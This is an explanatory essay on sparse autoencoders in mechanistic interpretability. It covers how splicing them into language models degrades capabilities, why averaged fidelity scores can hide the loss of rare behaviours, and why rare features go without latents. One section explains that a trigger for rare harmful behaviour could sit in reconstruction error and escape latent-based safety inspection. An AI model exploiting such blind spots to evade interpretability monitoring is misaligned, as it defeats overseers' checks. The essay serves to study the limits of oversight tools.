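# Which Capabilities a Sparse Autoencoder Loses First: Rare Behaviours or Common Predictions

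## What does it mean for a sparse autoencoder to lose a capability?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks a language model's internal activity into parts a person can inspect. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. An SAE only approximates the original activity. If a researcher replaces the original activity with this approximation, the model still writes text, but its predictions get worse. A single score for how much worse they get doesn't show which abilities suffered. Rare and specialised abilities might go first, everyday predictions might degrade just as much, or the damage might follow gaps in the SAE's training text.

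A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Researchers score these predictions by cross-entropy, which is the average, over a long text, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, its score is 0.69 units, called nats. If the probability was 0.01, the score is 4.6 nats. The model uses these next-token probabilities for everything else it can do, such as translating a sentence or refusing a request.

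The model turns text into probabilities by passing it through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back, so the vector accumulates the results of earlier layers. An SAE rewrites the vector's value at a given layer and token, which is called an activation.

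### How the autoencoder rewrites an activation

Write $h$ for one activation. An encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$. In a common form:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + c), \qquad \hat{h} = b + Dz$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts $W$, $c$, $b$ and $D$. Each entry of $z$ is called a latent and has its own column of $D$, which is a fixed direction in activation space. The reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is therefore a constant plus a weighted sum of the few directions whose latents are active. The number of latents can be very large, as in the SAE for GPT-4 from OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which has 16 million. Researchers hope that each latent matches a feature, meaning a property that the language model represents, such as "this text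 is in French", but a given latent may not.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the usual training objective as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the activations in the training data. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on active latents, which pushes most entries of $z$ to zero while the length of $z$ stays fixed, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the training gives up for that sparsity. In many SAEs $\Omega$ is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the latents. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, in an update of April 2024, weighted that penalty by 5 and treated the resulting loss as a useful proxy for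 quality, since nobody had a gold standard.

The L1 penalty also makes active latents weaker than they should be, because reducing a latent's value always reduces the penalty. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by separating the choice of which latents fire from the estimate of how strongly they fire. A TopK SAE handles it more simply, by keeping exactly $k$ latents for each token. For SAEs in which the number of active latents varies, researchers report the average, called L0.

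Training rewards reconstructions that are close to the original activations, averaged over the text the researchers chose. Neither term of the objective measures what the language model does with the activation afterwards, so a small error can still change a later layer's output considerably, and a larger one may hardly change it.

### Splicing, and which model loses the capability

To test how the approximation affects predictions, researchers run the language model up to the chosen layer, pass the activation $h$ through the SAE, replace $h$ with the output $\hat{h}$, and let the remaining layers run as usual. EleutherAI's *Generating text using NL to simulate activations* did this with Google's Gemma 2 9b on 100 sequences of 64 tokens each, replacing the layer 11 activation for every token and collecting the resulting predictions. Researchers measure the effect as the rise in average cross-entropy.

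Lamsiyah and colleagues give a piece of algebra that shows what a splice removes. Call the reconstruction error $e = h - \hat{h}$. Suppose a researcher wants to change some latents, from $z$ to $z'$, without also damaging the model by the SAE's inaccuracy. She adds the error back:

$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z)$$

If she changes nothing, so that $z' = z$, the right-hand side equals $h$ and the model runs exactly as before. A plain splice is the same operation without $e$. So if the model loses an ability under splicing, it needs $e$ at that layer to exercise that ability.

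"The SAE loses a capability" is shorthand for saying that the spliced model can no longer do something the original model could, because the SAE doesn't capture part of the original computation. The SAE itself has no capabilities of this kind. The original model keeps all its weights and behaves as before once the researcher removes the splice. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) describes an SAE as a "learned lossy codec". Similarly, a poorly compressed copy of a recording loses some of the sound, but the master tape is unchanged.

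Loss in this sense comes in degrees. A model that gave the right answer with probability 0.95 may give it with probability 0.6 after splicing, which only some tests will count as a failure. Losing a capability is also different from lacking a latent for it. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that information can be present even when its latent is inactive, because a more specialised latent can carry the broader property. A spliced model may also fail even though the SAE has a suitable latent, because the encoder may not have activated it or the SAE's error may have given later layers inputs unlike any they normally get.

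### Three senses of "rare"

The suggestion that rare capabilities are lost first can mean at least three things, because "rare" can describe the model's inputs, its outputs, or the link between them.

A rare input is a token, topic or context that seldom occurs in the text used, such as the name of the English market town Ashby-de-la-Zouch. A rare output is a continuation to which the model gives low probability in its context, even if the context is ordinary. A reply to "How are you?" that begins with "Ultramarine" is a rare output. A rare behaviour is something the model does reliably, but only in situations that seldom arise. For example, a model might always refuse to help forge a signature on a relative's will, but few users ever ask it to.

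These can easily differ. After "Ashby-de-la-", a capable model gives "Zouch" a high probability, so a rare input leads to a very likely output. The forgery request consists of everyday words, and only their combination is unusual. The refusal probably opens with a stock phrase that the model often uses. A study that sorted tokens by frequency would class both the request and the refusal as common, and so miss the rare behaviour.

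Splicing could also affect them differently. An SAE might reduce the town's name to something like "some English town" while leaving the rest of a sentence about bus times intact. It might reconstruct every word of the forgery request but drop whatever in the activation marks the request as one to refuse, in which case the spliced model helps with the forgery. A splice might make the reply "Ultramarine" more or less likely, but it would be odd to call either change the loss of a capability. Evidence about improbable outputs is therefore little help by itself in judging whether a model's specialised skills survive.

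### Bushnaq's conjecture

The question in its present form goes back to a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Lucius Bushnaq, who has worked at Apollo Research, argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, his page of short posts, that SAEs reconstruct activations much less well than most readers of the literature suppose. He estimated that splicing a single leading SAE into the residual stream usually reduces a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best case he knew of was OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE from 2024, at about a tenth of the compute. He extrapolated these figures from scaling curves, which relate a model's loss to its training compute, and he offered the range for SAEs in general as a guess.

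Someone in the thread then asked about KL divergence, which measures how far the spliced model's output probabilities are from the original's. Bushnaq doubted that it would help, because the same divergence probably means more destruction in a stronger model. He gave the example of removing 95% of a model's circuits, each a group of components that jointly carry out one piece of computation. GPT-2's output may then look quite different, but the output of the far more capable GPT-4 may change little, since the remaining 5% of its circuits might be enough to get many of the most common predictions roughly right.

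This is a conjecture. The percentages are illustrative, and Bushnaq reports no experiment that counted a model's circuits or removed 95% of them. Still, the reasoning is plausible. If a few simple patterns cover most of the tokens in ordinary text, a model could lose much of its specialised machinery and still produce nearly the same probabilities for most tokens. "Common" here describes how often a kind of prediction comes up, so the conjecture concerns rare inputs and rare behaviours, and does not bear directly on improbable continuations like "Ultramarine".

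However, Bushnaq's conjecture doesn't establish which capabilities are lost first. It works only if the surviving 5% includes the circuits that serve common predictions. If a random 5% survived, the spliced model might fail at ordinary grammar too. On Bushnaq's argument, heavy damage could cause only a modest change in output, but we would need separate evidence that SAE training preserves the common circuits at the expense of the rest.

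We also can't infer from his compute estimate which abilities the spliced GPT-4 keeps. Two models can have the same average loss but different strengths, so a spliced GPT-4 that scores like a model trained with a tenth of the compute may not have the same abilities as that model.

### The replies

Most people who replied accepted that SAEs do damage but disagreed about how much it matters. One participant saw no important difference between KL divergence and the rise in cross-entropy, in which case Bushnaq's worry would apply equally to both. Another proposed comparing benchmark scores by subject with and without the SAE. Someone responded that such work existed but fell far short of what the topic deserved, and that people who train SAEs should spend some time talking to the degraded model to find out how it is worse.

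In a more substantial reply, the writer accepted the drop in effective computation but denied that it settles the method's value. The writer usually looked at the change in cross-entropy, thought nobody yet knew how to evaluate SAEs, and guessed that they could still be useful. On this view, researchers should judge SAEs by how much they help with practical tasks.

Researchers have since tried that, with mixed results. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). Researchers still disagree about steering, which means pushing a model's output in a chosen direction by editing its activations. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can beat simple baselines, while a well-known 2025 result found that they could not. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of steering a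 model into a chosen language, where a simple method on raw activations scored 84.5 and its SAE counterpart scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE itself may not explain the gap.

None of this is evidence against the conjecture. A researcher needs only one working latent to steer a model towards French, and the test doesn't measure the other abilities that the SAE misses.

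Another participant agreed with Bushnaq about effective computation and also wanted to measure how well people can explain when each latent fires. Bushnaq's own post contains a reason to add this measure. The raw coordinates of an activation reconstruct it perfectly but explain nothing.

Elsewhere on the same page, Bushnaq imagines a model that represents a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional space of attributes such as furriness and size. Some circuits use the elephant direction, and others use the size direction. A dictionary of the thousand animals and a dictionary of the fifty attributes would each reconstruct the activation exactly, so splicing in either one would leave the model's output unchanged. But with the animal dictionary, a circuit that depends on size would appear as a thousand small connections to animals. A critic in the thread objected that the attributes are then the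 real units and the animals are just bundles of them. Bushnaq replied that some circuits still use the elephant direction, and that these would be very hard to recognise in a dictionary of attributes. If he is right, a model can keep a capability in full with the SAE spliced in, even when the SAE gives a misleading picture of how that capability works.

### Why it matters for finding unusual behaviour

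The order of loss matters most to people who use SAEs to look for behaviour they have not yet seen. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's aims monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and predicting how they will act in new situations. Some researchers hoped to go further and achieve "enumerative safety" by describing every part of a network and checking that each looks safe. Sam Marks remarks in *All of Sam Marks's Comments + Replies* that many people, perhaps most, were excited about SAEs as a step towards this, though Bushnaq thought such considerations premature. Any such search covers only what the SAE captures. Suppose a model behaves badly under one unusual condition, and the part of the activation that triggers the behaviour falls into the reconstruction error. The deployed model still has the behaviour,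 because it runs without the SAE, but a researcher who reads through the latents finds nothing wrong. If SAEs lose rare behaviours first, the search will miss most often the behaviours it is meant to find. If the damage falls mainly on everyday predictions, a poor splice score is much less of a warning to her, and if it follows gaps in the SAE's training text, she can address it by choosing different text.

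## Why do average measures of fidelity hide what was lost?

Researchers usually measure an SAE's fidelity with one or more of four numbers: variance explained, the increase in loss when the SAE's reconstruction is spliced into the model, loss recovered and KL divergence. Each is an average over a sample of text, so a splice that slightly worsens every prediction can score the same as one that ruins a few. Variance explained and loss recovered are also percentages with a zero point set by such a poor baseline that a badly damaged model can score in the high nineties.

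### Variance explained

Variance explained compares the reconstruction with the original activation and ignores the model's predictions. The formula in *Aligned Training* (2026), a paper on making SAEs more stable, amounts to

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation. An SAE that output the mean every time would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports the fraction on its own, as normalised mean squared error, so there a lower number is better.

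The formula averages over directions in activation space as well as over tokens, and directions in which activations vary more count for more. In some models, one direction accounts for nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction holds 99.89% of the variance in a middle layer of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, because a few tokens have enormous activations. Their SAEs for that layer reproduced this direction almost exactly and so explained 99.96% of the total variance, but they left 33% of the combined variance in the other directions unexplained. Those directions hold only 0.11% of the total variance, so the unexplained third is only about 0.04% of the total.

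Many published SAEs don't have this problem. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the dominant direction raised the unexplained share of variance by only 2 to 5 per cent of its original value. For Qwen Scope it rose about 99-fold, though nearly all of that increase disappeared when they excluded tokens with extreme activations, as Qwen Scope's developers had done in training. To interpret "99.9% of variance explained", readers therefore need to know how the researchers normalised the activations and which tokens they kept.

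### Splice cost and KL divergence

Splice cost measures the effect on predictions. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) gives the standard definition, which in the notation used here is

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE} = \mathrm{CE}_{\hat{h}} - \mathrm{CE}_{h}$$

where CE is cross-entropy and the subscript shows which activation the later layers receive. Since cross-entropy depends only on the token that actually came next, splice cost ignores how the model divided the remaining probability among other tokens.

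KL divergence takes every possible next token into account. In a given context, let $P(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives to token $y$, and $Q(y)$ the probability after splicing. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

and researchers average this over the contexts in a test text. It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise.

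The two measures are closely related. Let $T(y)$ be the probability that the text continues with $y$ in this context. The expected splice cost there is

$$\sum_y T(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

This is the KL formula with $T$ in place of $P$ as the weights. The two measures agree for every possible splice only if $T = P$, meaning the text follows the model's own probabilities. This is true when the model generated the test text by sampling from its predictions, and nearly true when it predicts human text extremely well. In those cases, the LessWrong participant who saw no important difference between the measures was right.

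On other text they can disagree even about whether anything got worse. Suppose the model gives "river" a probability of 0.6 and "bridge" 0.4, and the test text always continues with "river". A splice changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. The splice cost is $\ln(0.6/0.8)$, or −0.29 nats, so the spliced model looks better than the original. The KL divergence is +0.10 nats, because the spliced model now behaves differently. A little rearrangement shows why this can happen:

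$$\text{expected splice cost} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\,\Vert\,Q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\,\Vert\,P)$$

Splice cost compares how well each model predicts the text, so it does not directly measure how much the two models' predictions differ.

### Why 98% recovered can be a poor score

A splice cost of 0.1 nats is hard to interpret without some reference point, so many papers convert it into a percentage. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, use the standard version, called loss recovered:

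$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_0 - \mathrm{CE}_{\hat{h}}}{\mathrm{CE}_0 - \mathrm{CE}_h}$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}_0$ is the model's loss under zero ablation, which replaces the activation with zeros. An SAE scores 100% if splicing leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if splicing raises it as much as zero ablation does.

Deleting the residual stream halfway through a model greatly increases its loss, because it erases everything the earlier layers computed. If a model's loss is 2 nats when intact, 3 with an SAE spliced in and 13 after deletion, the SAE recovers (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91%, of the loss that deletion adds. But the remaining increase of one nat is large, since it lowers the geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the correct token from 13.5% to 5%.

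The scale sets zero at a loss of 13 nats. A program that ignored the text and gave each of 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of only 10.8 nats, so it would recover 20%. One researcher guessed that substituting GPT-2 for GPT-4 would recover about 90% of GPT-4's loss, although GPT-2 has only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's abilities.

The loss-recovered scale also compresses large differences into a few percentage points. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained an ordinary TopK SAE at each layer of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Splicing in the SAE raised the model's loss by 0.070 nats at layer 3 and by 0.389 at layer 15, more than five times as much, but loss recovered fell only from 98.9% to 94.5%.

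*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an even narrower range. SAEs trained on 5 million randomly chosen tokens recovered 99.5% of the loss, and SAEs trained on 500 million recovered 99.7%. This difference is small, but cutting the unrecovered share from 0.5% to 0.3% would reduce the loss added by splicing in the SAE by about 40%, allowing for rounding. These SAEs also used well over a thousand active latents per token, so high scores were easy to get.

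Some researchers prefer mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average value instead of zeros and raises the loss less. If mean ablation gave a loss of 8 nats in the example above, the same SAE would recover 83% instead of 91%. So a loss-recovered score means little unless the paper also gives the intact loss and the baseline. Bushnaq complained that papers don't always report these.

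### Translating the loss into training compute

The zero-ablation measure can make an SAE look better than it is. OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE with 16 million latents scored 98.2% on it, yet GPT-4 with this SAE spliced in predicts only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives the 98.2% only in a footnote, for completeness, and argues that even a reconstruction that explains the model's behaviour very poorly can score well on this measure. Its main text converts the loss into pretraining compute, which gives the 10% figure that Bushnaq cited as his best case.

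The conversion relies on a fitted scaling curve. A common form is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Let $r = L(C) - L_\infty$ be the part of the intact model's loss that more compute could still remove, and let $\Delta$ be the splice cost. The spliced model then matches a model trained with a fraction

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{r}{r+\Delta}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

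of the original compute. Some invented numbers show how this behaves. If $r$ is 0.4 nats and $\alpha$ is 0.15, a splice cost of 0.165 nats brings the model down to a tenth of its compute. With the 11-nat gap from the earlier example, the same splice would recover 98.5% of the loss. A high recovery score and a 90% loss of effective compute are easily compatible.

The measure also depends on how good the model was to begin with. If $r$ were 0.8 nats, as in a weaker model of the same family, a loss increase of 0.165 nats from splicing would leave 29% of the compute. Bushnaq made this point when he wrote that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. The last few tenths of a nat of improvement take the most compute to achieve, and presumably account for much of the difference between a strong model and a mediocre one.

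People who train SAEs have raised several objections to the compute-equivalent measure. One is that it requires information about smaller language models, which the SAE alone can't provide. The measure's defenders answer that small models need little compute compared with the large one, and that many model families already include them.

A more serious worry is that scaling curves are hard to fit precisely enough. In the formula above, if $\alpha$ were 0.10 instead of 0.15, the first example would leave 3% of the compute instead of 10%. I would therefore treat the GPT-4 result as accurate to within an order of magnitude, unless the fitted curve is unusually good.

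Compute figures from different parts of a model also aren't comparable, because splicing an SAE into the output of an attention layer usually affects the loss only slightly, while splicing one into the residual stream affects it most. A supporter of the measure replied to this objection, rightly, I think, that the same is true of any score based on reconstruction, because different parts of the model carry information of different importance.

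The conversion shows that 98.2% is not nearly perfect. But it only expresses the average loss in different units, so it still can't show which abilities the spliced GPT-4 keeps.

### What an average over predictions conceals

Consider a behaviour that matters in 1 of every 10,000 predictions. Suppose that a splice makes each of those predictions 5 nats worse, which would reduce a probability of 0.9 to 0.006. For practical purposes the behaviour is gone. Its contribution to the splice cost is

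$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 5 = 0.0005 \text{ nats}$$

For comparison, Delisle and Tan measured a splice cost of 0.089 nats over 18,097 predictions for one of their SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B. The lost behaviour would make up about 0.6% of that. An otherwise identical SAE that preserved the behaviour perfectly would have a splice cost of 0.0885 nats, and few readers would see a reason to prefer it.

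By the same arithmetic, about 178 behaviours as rare as this one and just as badly damaged would account for the entire 0.089 nats. Making every prediction slightly worse without losing any behaviour could produce the same total, so we can't tell from this figure which happened.

The measurement also wouldn't reliably include the behaviour. A test of 18,097 predictions would contain it about twice on average, and if the occurrences were independent, about one test in six wouldn't contain it at all. A test of a million predictions would reliably include it, with about 100 occurrences, but the behaviour's share of the average would still be 0.6%.

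If splicing in a sparse autoencoder raises the loss by an average of 0.09 nats per token, the increase could be 0.09 on every token. Each correct token would then keep 91% of its former probability, so a probability of 0.9 would drop to 0.82. The increase could also be zero on 99% of tokens and 9 nats on the other 1%, where a probability of 0.9 would drop to about 0.0001. A user might not notice the first change, but in the second case the model has lost something completely, and what it has lost depends on which tokens make up the 1%.

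An uneven distribution doesn't by itself support the idea that rare abilities go first, either. The badly damaged 1% might be medical terms or commas after long clauses, and we would have to look at the individual predictions to find out. Averages also allow improvements to cancel damage. For example, a splice that lowers the loss by 1 nat on half of the predictions and raises it by 1.18 nats on the other half raises the average loss by 0.09 nats, the same as before.

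### Unlikely continuations and KL divergence

KL divergence partly solves the last of these problems, because it can't be negative, so changes in opposite directions can't cancel between contexts. But it averages over contexts in the same way as splice cost, so a behaviour that arises once in 10,000 predictions is just as diluted. It also averages over continuations within each context, weighted by the probability the original model gave them, so it is insensitive to rare outputs.

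Suppose that the original model gives some continuation a probability of 0.0001 and the spliced model gives it 0.000001, with the other continuations sharing the difference in proportion. The continuation itself contributes

$$0.0001 \times \ln 100 \approx 0.00046 \text{ nats}$$

Suppose a continuation has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in a million once the autoencoder is spliced in. This drop adds about 0.00046 nats to the KL divergence at that context. The other continuations become slightly more likely, which takes off about 0.0001 nats and leaves a total of about 0.00036. Over a million samples from this context, the original model would produce the continuation about 100 times and the spliced model about once.

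If the splice instead raised the continuation's probability from 0.000001 to 0.0001, the KL divergence would be even smaller, about 0.00009 nats. A splice could make a very unlikely and very undesirable reply a hundred times more common, and the change would not be detectable from an average KL of a few hundredths of a nat.

How much this matters depends on the kind of rarity. When an already unlikely reply like "Ultramarine" becomes less likely, the model seldom loses an ability. But a rare behaviour, such as refusing the forgery request, has a high probability in its own context, so the KL divergence there would be large if the splice removed it. Averaging that one large value with thousands of small ones hides the loss.

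### A spliced model that scores better than the original

Average loss does not measure how well a splice preserves the model, because an SAE can score better than the original activation. In 2026 Zeng and colleagues reported an SAE that does. They call the effect "reconstruction-better-than-original" and believe they were the first to report it.

Their method chooses a layer for each token instead of attaching the SAE to a fixed one. It scores several layers by multiplying the activation at each by the gradient of the log-probability of the next token, which estimates how much worse the prediction would be if that activation were zero. It then splices in the reconstruction at the layer with the highest normalised score. A single TopK SAE learns from all the selected activations. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 active latents per token, splicing lowered the cross-entropy by 0.20 nats, and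 loss recovered was 103%. An ordinary TopK SAE at layer 11 raised the cross-entropy by about 0.1 nats.

The improvement doesn't seem to come from using the true next token to choose the layer. When Zeng and colleagues used the model's own top prediction instead, the loss still fell by 0.21 nats. They also applied the selection rule to separately trained single-layer SAEs, and splicing those in raised the loss. The improvement also appeared in three other models from the Llama and Qwen families.

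The new SAE had the better loss, but its outputs were much further from those of the original model. Its KL divergence was 495, compared with 109 for the ordinary SAE. These figures are too large to be nats per token. They are probably totals over sequences of 512 tokens, which would make them about 0.97 and 0.21 nats per token.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers froze the encoder and retrained only the decoder, adding a penalty for KL divergence. The KL fell from 495 to 98, so the spliced model was closer to the original. But the change in cross-entropy from splicing went from −0.20 to +0.07, so the apparent improvement disappeared. Choosing between the two versions by cross-entropy would therefore favour the one that changed the model more.

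Zeng and colleagues interpret the higher KL as sharper prediction rather than corruption. In their account, the SAE discards parts of the activation that don't contribute to the current prediction, which leaves the model more confident in what it already favoured. When they added those parts back, the loss rose by 0.33 nats. This explains the average reasonably well, but sharpening is itself a change in behaviour, and it helped only some predictions. Where the original model's top guess was correct, the loss fell by 0.438 nats, so the correct token became about 1.5 times as likely. Where the top guess was wrong, the loss rose by 0.144 nats. The overall change of −0.20 combines a large improvement on predictions the model already had right with a smaller decline on those it had wrong.

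The harder predictions don't necessarily depend on rare abilities, since a model can get an obscure fact right and the next word of a chatty email wrong. Still, the split shows that splicing in the autoencoder can lower the average loss while making a large class of predictions worse.

According to the formula, the expected splice cost can be negative only if the original model's probabilities $P$ differ from the text's probabilities $T$. All four models had been trained to follow instructions, and the test text came from the web. Instruction training teaches a model habits, such as refusing some requests, that don't help it predict web text. A splice that partly undid this training could lower the loss on web pages while removing behaviour the developers deliberately added. It is unknown whether this happened here, but a low cross-entropy could not rule it out.

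### What the averages can establish

Averages still work well for comparing SAEs on the same model, layer and text. In these comparisons, loss recovered is splice cost on a different scale, so both rank the SAEs in the same order, even though loss recovered's zero point makes its scores look better. A clearly positive splice cost is also good evidence that the SAE has missed something the model uses. But an SAE can have a low average splice cost and still miss something important.

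One average can also substitute for another under controlled conditions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that mean squared error follows a clean power law with both KL divergence and splice cost when only the size of the SAE varies and the number of active latents stays fixed. A researcher studying how SAEs improve with size can therefore use squared error, which takes little compute to measure. The relationship can fail when the number of active latents changes after training. The measures also agree less closely across different SAE designs. The new type of SAE in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* had a lower reconstruction error than the SAE it started from in all eight main comparisons, but its splice cost was lower in only six and tied in the other two.

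Fidelity scores are also sensitive to general quality. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They did significantly better in 21 of 30 on a test of whether single latents match known concepts, and in 20 of 30 on a test of editing the model's behaviour through the latents. With three training runs per setting, these practical tests may have been too noisy to detect smaller differences. Part of the gain in reconstruction may also have no practical benefit.

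Karvonen and colleagues lean towards the second view. They trained more than 200 SAEs and found that higher fidelity did not reliably improve performance on practical tasks. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, did slightly worse on the usual fidelity scores but much better at keeping concepts separate. They regard a good trade-off between fidelity and sparsity as "necessary but not sufficient".

A *very* low KL divergence does more than this, because it puts a mathematical limit on the damage. Suppose that the original model gives some behaviour a probability of 0.95 in a certain context, and that splicing reduces it to 0.05. Whatever happens to the individual continuations, the KL divergence in that context must be at least

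$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 2.65 \text{ nats}$$

KL is never negative, so other contexts can't cancel this out. If the average over a test text is 0.09 nats, reversals this severe can affect at most 0.09/2.65 of the predictions, or 3.4%. The model's ordinary behaviour can't have been destroyed wholesale, then, but hundreds of rare behaviours could be lost completely. The average KL would have to be below about 0.00027 nats to rule out such a reversal across all the occurrences of a behaviour that arises once in 10,000 predictions. If the conversion above is right, the average KL for the ordinary TopK SAE that Zeng and colleagues tested is about 800 times that limit.

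Splice cost offers no such guarantee, because improvements on some tokens can offset much worse predictions on others. The guarantee from KL divergence covers only single predictions in the kind of text the researcher tested. Small divergences add up over a long answer. At 0.001 nats per token, a 500-token reply accumulates 0.5 nats. If the test text consists of newspaper articles, even an average KL of zero places no limit on what the splice does when a user asks for help forging a signature on a will.

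## Why would rare features be left out first?

A large language model probably represents more features than an SAE has latents, so some features won't get their own latent. There is reason to expect these to be mostly rare features, because training minimises average error, and a latent that fires once in a million tokens can reduce that average only slightly.

### What one latent is worth

Suppose that the language model represents a feature by adding $a\,u$ to the activation, where $u$ is a unit vector belonging to the feature and $a$ is the feature's strength on the current token. The feature is active, meaning that $a$ isn't zero, on a fraction $f$ of tokens, and on those tokens $a^2$ averages $s$. If no latent captures the feature, the reconstruction misses it by a squared distance of $a^2$ each time it appears. Averaged over all tokens, this adds

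$$f \times s$$

to the squared error. A perfect latent would remove that amount, and no latent for this feature could remove more. The exact saving is slightly smaller, because the decoder's constant $b$ can already supply the feature's average value. For a feature of constant strength it is $fs(1-f)$, which is almost the same as $fs$ when $f$ is small. An SAE with room for $m$ latents therefore reaches the lowest error if it has latents for the $m$ features with the largest products.

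In an invented example, one feature marks double spaces in web pages and another marks requests to forge a signature. The double-space feature is active on one token in a thousand with a mean squared strength of 1, so a latent for it reduces the average squared reconstruction error by at most 0.001. The forgery feature is typically ten times as strong when active, with a mean squared strength of 100, but it is active on only one token in a million. A latent for it reduces the error by at most 0.000001 × 100, or 0.0001, which is a tenth as much. The forgery feature would have to be about 32 times as strong as the double-space feature for the two reductions to be equal.

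This comparison doesn't depend on how the language model uses either feature. Even if later layers ignored double spaces and needed the forgery feature to refuse, the SAE would still get a lower error by keeping the double-space feature. Importance could affect the outcome only through $s$, if the language model represents features more strongly when it relies on them.

Adding an L1 penalty changes how a feature's strength $a$ affects the benefit of giving it a latent, but the benefit still scales with the feature's frequency $f$. If $a > \lambda/2$, the latent value that minimises squared error plus penalty is $a - \lambda/2$, which lowers that total by $(a - \lambda/2)^2$ each time the feature appears. A feature that is always weaker than $\lambda/2$ gets no latent, however common it is.

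The derivation assumes that features don't overlap and that any number of latents can fire on one token. Neither is true of real SAEs. A model that represents more features than its activations have dimensions can't keep all the directions at right angles. If a rare feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a latent the SAE already has, that latent can reproduce 0.8², or 64%, of the feature's squared strength. A new latent would then save only $0.36fs$. Overlap makes a separate latent for the rare feature even less worthwhile, but the spliced model also loses less without one.

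Limiting the number of active latents has a different effect. In a TopK SAE, if the latents don't overlap, keeping the $k$ strongest on each token gives the lowest error on that token, regardless of how often they fire elsewhere. A rare feature that has a latent and appears strongly will be kept, while a common but weak feature may be dropped nearly every time. Frequency therefore matters mainly for whether a feature has a latent, and strength has more influence on whether that latent fires.

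### Frequency and dictionary size in Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that SAEs learn features roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common. Templeton's team trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model. They counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. By that definition, 65% of the largest SAE's latents were dead, leaving about 12 million live.

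To find out which concepts had a latent, the researchers gave the model a short prompt naming each concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude explained what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any of the explanations picked out that concept specifically. They tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching text similar to the SAEs' training data for its name with a space on either side.

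Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent, while most rare ones did not. Larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts in all four categories. For each SAE, Templeton and colleagues found the frequency above which a concept was more likely than not to have a latent. This threshold was always slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which in the largest SAE is a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided in an S shape. The chance of having a latent therefore rises gradually with frequency, and some concepts on either side of the threshold are exceptions.

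A simple model reproduces the threshold. Suppose that features follow Zipf's law, which describes word frequencies fairly well, so that the $n$th most common feature is active about $1/n$ as often as the most common one. If the most common feature is active on nearly every token, a dictionary of 12 million latents, filled in order of frequency, would run out at features active on one token in 12 million. Templeton and colleagues mention Zipf's law, but only as speculation.

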